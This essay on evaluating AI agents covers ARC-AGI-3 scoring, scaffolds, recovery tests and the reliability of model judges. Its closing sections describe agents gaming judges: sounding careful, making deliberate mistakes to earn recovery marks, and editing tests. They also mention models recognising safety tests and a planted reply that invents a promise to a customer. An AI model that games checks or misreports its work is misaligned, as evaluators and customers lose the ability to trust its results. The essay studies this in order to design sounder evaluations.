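An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 0.25 on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 0.01. The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number, with zero for unfinished levels. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. In a game with five levels, an agent that finishes only the first four can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

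The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it. Originally, it was the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which describes a study of 458 people, explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. A player who reasoned well could then fall far behind a lucky one. Switching to the median reduced the effect of luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score per level from 1 to 1.15 so that players could make up for one poor level by doing very well on the others. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

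#### Scores and scaffolds

Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified model score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with the second kind of scaffold.

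In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes Astra's score to the scaffold, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The scaffold does explain the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. But the standard scaffold isn't neutral, because human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago, while a model using it can't unless it wrote a note. The second scaffold may therefore be the fairer comparison with people. The standard one is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize now reports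 both.

A scaffold can also give a model a method. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this scaffold and 95.35% with it. The researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so some of the increase comes from the second attempt.

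#### What the efficiency score leaves out

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, The Decoder cautioned that the benchmark doesn't measure people and machines on the same scale. One reason is that it counts only moves that affect the game, so an agent can test thousands of plans in its own simulation and then make a few good moves. This suits a test of how much experience an agent needs, but not of how much computing it needs. The count also starts at the first move in a game, so it leaves out everything the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition would include.

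The human baseline is also higher than typical human performance. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Its figures for the 25 public games show that people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Because the baseline for each level leaves out people who didn't complete it, a typical participant would score well below 100%.

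The score is also hard to interpret because it combines completion with efficiency. An agent that finishes every level with ten times as many actions as the human baseline scores 1%, while one that finishes only the first of five levels, at the baseline rate, scores 1/15, or 6.7%. A reader who saw only these scores might think the second agent had got further. The low scores of early 2026 therefore don't show how many levels the models could finish.

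The strongest models have reached the measure's ceiling. At its highest reasoning setting, with the scaffold that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A level finished at that average rate would score about 4.3 if scores weren't capped at 1.15. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has passed the human baseline for efficiency, but doesn't regard this as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

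### How much the agent may spend

An agent's score also depends on how many tokens or steps it may use. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. With the other scaffold, which let the model keep its reasoning, the scores were 98.0% and 98.6%, so extra reasoning made much less difference.

A higher reasoning setting doesn't always cost more in total. The standard run cost $38,166 at the "low" setting and $26,098 at the highest setting. An agent that thinks more before each move may understand the game sooner and need fewer moves.

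Limits on a run can also hide ability, as in the simulated cyberattacks, where success kept rising up to 50 million tokens. OSWorld-Pro allowed agents 250 steps, compared with 100 on OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 5 used 109 steps on average, so a 100-step limit would have cut off some of its runs.

The token limit can even change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A completes 40% of tasks with a million tokens and 80% with ten million, while agent B completes 60% and 65%. B is the better choice for a user limited to a million tokens, and A for a user who can use ten million. An evaluator who reports a single score makes that choice for the reader, so it is better to report scores at several limits.

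### Testing recovery

An agent that makes no mistakes has no recovery to score. Comparing how agents handle their own mistakes can also be unfair, because a strong agent may go wrong only at the hardest points. An evaluator can deal with both problems by causing the same failure for every agent. In the invoice task, the spreadsheet program could crash just after the agent enters the amount. The evaluator would then check whether the agent reopened the program, restored the amount and sent the right file. Running the same task without the crash gives a comparison:

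success retained = P(success | failure caused) / P(success | no failure caused)

Xuan and colleagues think one of the clearest advantages of interactive evaluation is that it lets evaluators observe recovery. In *TRACE*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a form of recovery in agents that answer questions by searching the web. They planted "information traps", plausible but misleading information, and counted the steps until the agent found something useful again. They converted the average number of steps, D, into a score of e^(−0.1 × D).

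One agent, labelled robust, had a recovery score of 0.81, and another, labelled brittle, had 0.65. These scores correspond to delays of about two and four steps. On the main set of questions, a fifth of which had traps, the robust agent answered 62.5% correctly and the brittle one 58.8%. On 100 questions that all had traps, they answered 41.3% and 38.1% correctly. The robust agent kept 66% of its accuracy from the main set, and the brittle one kept 65%, so faster recovery hardly helped the robust agent answer more questions correctly. The questions with traps were also more complex, so the traps may not explain the whole drop.

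An agent can ignore a planted falsehood without repairing anything, unlike a crash or a missing file. OSWorld-Pro includes some real obstacles, because some of its subgoals turned out to be infeasible. The agent should then give up on the subgoal and preferably tell the user. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each infeasible subgoal, and Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Giving up early is only good if the subgoal is infeasible, so an evaluator should also check how often the agent abandons feasible ones.

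A cheaper approach is to look in existing logs for what an agent did after an error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, did this for coding agents with a rule that needs no judge:

score after an error = ½ × (1 if the type of action changes, otherwise 0) + ½ × (change in the set of files)

The change in files runs from 0, when the files are the same, to 1, when they are entirely different. It is only a rough sign of recovery. An agent that repeats a failed command on the same file scores 0, but so does one that fixes its own typing error with a second edit to the same file, which is often the best repair. An agent that opens an irrelevant file scores well.

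It is one of seven measures in a combined score. To test them, the researchers paired passing and failing runs of the same task. Each measure alone gave the passing run the higher score in 54 to 64% of pairs, and the combined score did so in 73%. The combined score can also distinguish between two passing runs. In one such pair, one agent fixed a bug in 36 steps, while the other took 73 and repeatedly had to interrupt stalled commands. Models trained on the highest-scoring successful runs also did better on SWE-bench Verified than models trained on randomly chosen successful runs, so the path contains useful information even among runs with the same outcome.

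### Combining the scores in TRACE

TRACE combines correctness, efficiency and recovery in a single *trajectory utility*:

U = A × √(E × C)

A is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is efficiency, which Chen and colleagues define as

E = (1 + 0.05 ln T) / (1 + ln K)

T is the number of steps and K is their total cost. A step costs up to 50% more if it and the previous step returned similar material and neither brought the agent closer to the answer. C is the average of the recovery score and a score for how well the cited evidence supports each claim in the answer.

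For a correct answer, U is the geometric mean of E and C, so a very low value of either sharply lowers U, as in Fourati's measure.

This measure changed the ranking of agents. Among the open-source agents, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the most questions correctly (65.8%) but had a utility of only 0.65. AgentFounder answered 60.1% correctly and had the highest utility, 0.81.

These averages don't fit the formula. A wrong answer gives a utility of 0, and the reported values of E and C are all below 1, so an agent that answers 60.1% of questions correctly should have an average utility of at most about 0.60. The published figures must come from some other calculation, and until someone explains it, the new ranking isn't good evidence that AgentFounder is the better agent.

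Another problem with TRACE is that a step counts as useful only if what the agent finds is more similar to the correct answer than anything it found before. A page that rules out a wrong answer may not qualify. If an agent finds a page very similar to the answer early on and then falls into a trap, it may never find a more similar one. It would then be scored as never having recovered, even if it spotted the trap at once and went on to answer correctly.

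## Who judges a trajectory, and can the judge be gamed?

TRACE's narrow rule for a useful step shows how much a trajectory score depends on the *judge*, meaning the person, program or model that evaluates the record.

People can judge almost anything they understand, including whether an agent did what the user meant. But they are slow, as the labelling of OSWorld-Pro showed, and even experienced graders of olympiad proofs made mistakes. Xuan and colleagues still think evaluators rely too little on people to judge a user's intentions or social behaviour, where an automatic score can look reliable but miss failures that are only apparent in context.

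Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run and always give the same result on the same log, but they catch only the problems their author anticipated. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. The shop could cancel only whole orders. The agent told the customer it could cancel the hose, then cancelled the entire order. No tool reported an error, so a rule that searches for error messages would miss the mistake.

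Model judges are much cheaper than people and can follow meaning that such rules miss. But earlier studies found that they are biased towards longer answers, answers in certain positions and text they wrote themselves. Most tests of model judges compare them with human labels, which may also be wrong.

### One fault in a correct run

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided human labels by planting the faults. The study uses a simulated customer-service desk that handles refund requests. A script follows the shop's procedure perfectly: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the authorised amount or escalates the case, and replies. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so the researcher knows exactly what is wrong and where. There were 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six faults:

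- The agent looks up the order again instead of the policy.
- It requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist.
- It pays a refund without checking eligibility.
- It pays the wrong amount.
- It stops before finishing.
- It adds an invented promise to its reply.

The first four faults do not change the reply to the customer. The simulated desk lets the agent issue a refund without checking eligibility, as a real payment system would.

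Mohammadi's main model judge was Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a workstation. In one version it saw only the request and the final reply. In another it saw the whole trajectory and had to check each step against the procedure. The usual way to score such a judge is by its *recall*, the share of faulty runs that it flags. Mohammadi also compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

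paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |
| 14B model, reply only | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| 14B model, each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 14B model, each step, majority of three tries | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| 8B model, each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

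The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it has the best recall in the table but is useless as a judge.

The reply-only judge has a milder form of the same problem. It can't detect faults that leave the reply unchanged, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of the runs containing them, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean originals of those runs just as often, so its paired discrimination on these faults was zero. Its overall paired discrimination of +0.16 came entirely from the two faults that change the reply.

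Subtracting 33% from 61% gives 28 points, not 16, because the judge flagged some kinds of request much more often than others. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the order was too old, non-refundable or somebody else's. Two of the faults can occur only where a refund is due, so the faulty runs included more of the requests the judge tended to flag anyway, an imbalance that pairing removes.

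The step-checking judge saw more than the reply-only judge and had different instructions. In October, Mohammadi separated the effects of these differences by showing the model every step but asking only whether the reply was good. On faults that left the reply unchanged, its paired discrimination was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it had to check each step. It caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. Seeing the steps was therefore necessary for catching these faults, and the instruction to check each step helped with the less obvious ones.

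### When faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this study were faulty, so about 85% of the reply-only judge's flags were correct. In ordinary use most runs are probably fine. If a share f of runs is faulty, and a judge flags a share r of the faulty runs and a share a of the clean ones, then

share of flags that are correct = f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × a)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. The reply-only judge would flag about 31 of them, along with about 314 of the 950 clean runs, so only about 9% of its 345 flags would be correct. A person checking every flagged run would read about eleven runs for each fault found, compared with an average of twenty if they picked runs at random.

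The step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to show that it never raises any. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate goes up to 3.6%. At that rate, it would correctly flag 43 runs and wrongly flag 34, so about 55% of its flags would be correct. An evaluator needs many clean runs as well as many faulty ones to decide whether a judge is good enough for rare faults.

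### An invented promise

The step-checking judge was weakest at checking the agent's reply. It flagged only 18% of the runs in which the agent followed the procedure and then told the customer something untrue. One reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appears in the log. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

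There were only four invented sentences. The judge caught the one offering a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the others in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of the 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A developer who needs to catch false promises could separately check the reply against the log, though Mohammadi didn't test this.

Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict tripled the time per run, from about 10 seconds to 30, without a measurable gain. Voting helps only if a judge's mistakes vary from one try to the next, and in 32 of the 42 promises where the majority missed the fault, all three tries missed it.

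### Faults that agents make themselves

Because planted faults may differ from the mistakes agents make, Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. The fixed rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all of which stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a resolution, a pattern absent from the planted faults. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that had passed.

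Thirteen faulty runs are too few to show which judge is better, and the model was judging its own work. They do suggest that 86% is too optimistic for this judge in real use. The other figures also come from one simulated desk and two small models, and a stronger judge might notice the subscription. Software can affect the results too. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on the same input with a newer version of the program that runs the model, the judge's recall on some faults fell by more than 50 points.

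A judge that sees only the request and the reply, and can't look anything up, can't distinguish two runs whose replies are identical. This finding should carry over to any model.

### Scoring without a model judge

Flynt uses no model judges. GroundEval, the program that checks which documents an agent opened, works from a *contract*, a machine-readable list of what the agent has to check, which documents count as evidence and who may see them. The software drafts the contract by observing an agent at work, and a person corrects it. The contract allows an agent to search in any order.

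Some of its questions ask what a particular employee could have known on a particular date. In one, the employee worked in human resources, which had no access to meeting transcripts. The agent opened several transcripts, saw that the employee had attended a meeting with the people in question, and concluded that the employee could have known about their later discussion. A reader might find this convincing, but the program recorded seven access violations. It is supposed to penalise them with

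score = (w₁ × answer + w₂ × trajectory) × (1 − v)²

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and v is the rate of violations. If half the agent's tool calls break a rule, it keeps a quarter of its score.

Rules can also go wrong, and a program that always gives the same log the same score can repeat a mistake every time. In this case, the answer scored 0 with a weight of 0.4 and the trajectory scored 0.384 with a weight of 0.6, which gives 0.230 before any penalty. The published score after the penalty is also 0.230, so the violations don't seem to have reduced it at that stage.

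Flynt's comparison, in which two model judges approved a response that GroundEval scored at 0.000, is weaker evidence against model judges than it first appears. The judges were given only the question and the agent's prose, while GroundEval had the log and the correct answer. The 0.000 is the score for the answer alone, which was false because the agent said a page didn't exist when it did. An ordinary answer key would also have given it zero. GroundEval's combined score for the run was 0.191. A fairer comparison would give the model judges the log too, since having the log made a large difference in Mohammadi's study.

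It is also unclear how well GroundEval's scores reflect an agent's competence. On questions about whether something had happened, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers scored an average of 0.36 when it could search the documents and 0.49 when it had to guess. Its searches may have misled it, or some contracts may reject reasonable answers. Having people grade a sample of the same runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

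### Finding the step that went wrong

A developer who already knows that a run failed mainly wants to know where. Phan and colleagues built LiteTrajEval for this purpose, combining rules with a single call to a model:

1. A model reads outputs from earlier runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. This happens once for each kind of work.
2. For each new run, a program applies the rules and shortens the log to 50,000 characters, cutting ordinary steps before suspicious ones.
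3. A model reads the shortened log and names the steps where the agent went wrong.

A test of LiteTrajEval used 73 failed runs in which people had marked the faults. The rules alone flagged 57% of the runs in one set and 31% in the other, which shows how many failures produce no obvious error. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, LiteTrajEval flagged 98% and 90%. Among the runs it flagged, it named a step within three steps of the human label for 83% and 82% of the faults, compared with 45% and 59% for AgentRx, an earlier tool that calls the model several times per run. Evaluating all the runs cost $0.42 and took about half an hour with LiteTrajEval, compared with $2.46 and more than four hours with AgentRx.

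Every run in the test had failed, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. A judge that flagged everything, as the 8B model nearly did, would have detected 100% of the failures. The measure also doesn't penalise a tool for naming extra steps. In the garden hose case, people marked step 33. LiteTrajEval named steps 31, 33 and 35, while AgentRx named only step 11. With a tolerance of three steps, LiteTrajEval's guesses cover steps 28 to 38. Its lead may partly come from making more guesses. The tool is still useful to a developer searching a long log, but these results don't justify using it to decide whether a run failed.

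### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge can check an agent's work directly instead of relying on the log. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restored each environment to the state the agent left it in, then let a judge model inspect files, query the database or operate the desktop. For web research, it could search the web. Across 516 runs, these tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1.

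F1 here combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of successful runs that it passes. Unlike the F1 in ProcessBench, it gives a judge credit for approving everything. About half the file and database runs succeeded, so a judge that passed them all would score around 67. Even with tools, GPT-5-mini scored 67.5 and 67.3 on these two groups. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 72.6 and 72.7, which is better but still far from reliable.

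Letting the judge take more turns with its tools improved its verdicts. Giving it more time to reason had mixed effects. GPT-5-mini did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, then slightly worse at its high one. More reasoning probably can't make up for evidence missing from the log.

### Can agents learn to please the judge?

If evaluators score trajectories, developers have a reason to train systems to earn high scores. A system might learn to write long plans, announce that it is double-checking, and make small mistakes so that it can correct them, without getting better at the task. One of the judge models in Flynt's comparison described an agent's reasoning as "tight and well-structured" and credited the agent with checking all the relevant activity that day, although the agent had never opened the page that mattered. Nobody had trained that agent to impress the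 judge, but training could easily reward this kind of text.

Xuan and colleagues reply that evaluators should score what happened rather than how careful the text sounds. To test recovery, they would cause a failure and check whether the agent repairs it. They would measure efficiency by counting redundant tool calls and unnecessary changes, and safety by counting broken constraints and harmful operations.

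This prevents the simplest kind of gaming, since an agent can't reopen a crashed spreadsheet by writing that it is being careful. Having the evaluator cause the failure prevents another kind. If agents could earn recovery marks for their own mistakes, they could open the wrong invoice on purpose and close it at the next step. TRACE's formula would give that recovery a score of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90.

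But agents can also perform actions for show. GroundEval gives credit for looking in the right places, so an agent could open all the right documents and ignore what they say. A penalty for unnecessary actions won't prevent this if the evaluator requires the agent to open those documents, though altering a document could reveal that the agent ignored it.

Some faults also appear only in the text. The reply about the subscription followed a perfect series of actions but would still mislead a customer. To catch such faults, a judge has to read the text and compare it with the log. The answer from Xuan and colleagues therefore works well for recovery, cost and many kinds of rule-breaking, but it can't replace reading altogether.

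Agents have also gamed outcome scores, for example by editing the tests, so gaming isn't a reason to go back to scoring only outcomes. Evaluators need to keep checking whether a trajectory score still predicts success on new tasks after developers start training for it. If the score keeps rising and later success doesn't, systems are probably learning to satisfy the judge. Xuan and colleagues also recommend private test environments, audits of suspiciously efficient runs, and repeating an evaluation with a different judge. A system that does well under only one of two equally accurate judges may have learned what that judge rewards.

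A good trajectory is also weaker evidence if the system recognised the test. Models increasingly recognise tests, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). This adds to the monitoring problems that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026.

### Do judges need judges?

Whoever checks a model's verdict on an agent may need checking too, unless they know the right verdict without having to judge the run. Mohammadi knew which runs were faulty because a program had made them faulty. In other cases, a database shows whether a reservation exists, or proof-checking software accepts each step of a proof.

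A judge doesn't have to be perfect either, if evaluators know how often it is wrong. A judge with recall r and false-alarm rate a will flag a share q = f × r + (1 − f) × a of all runs. The true share of faulty runs is then

f = (q − a) / (r − a)

Suppose the reply-only judge flags 35% of a company's runs. Given its measured detection rate of 0.61 and false-alarm rate of 0.33, about 7% of the runs are faulty, though the flags don't show which ones. If the false-alarm rate were really 0.30, the estimate would be about 16%. For a weak judge, small errors in the measured rates therefore change the corrected estimate a lot.

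Those rates also have to hold for the runs being judged. The step-checking judge missed a larger share of an agent's own early stops than of planted ones, so planted faults can't fully replace examples from real use. A company that relies on a model judge could have people label a random sample of its own runs, including some that the judge passed, and label a new sample whenever the agent, the judge or the software changes. This costs far less than having people judge every run. People will make some mistakes too, but if two of them label the same runs independently, their disagreements give a rough idea of how many.
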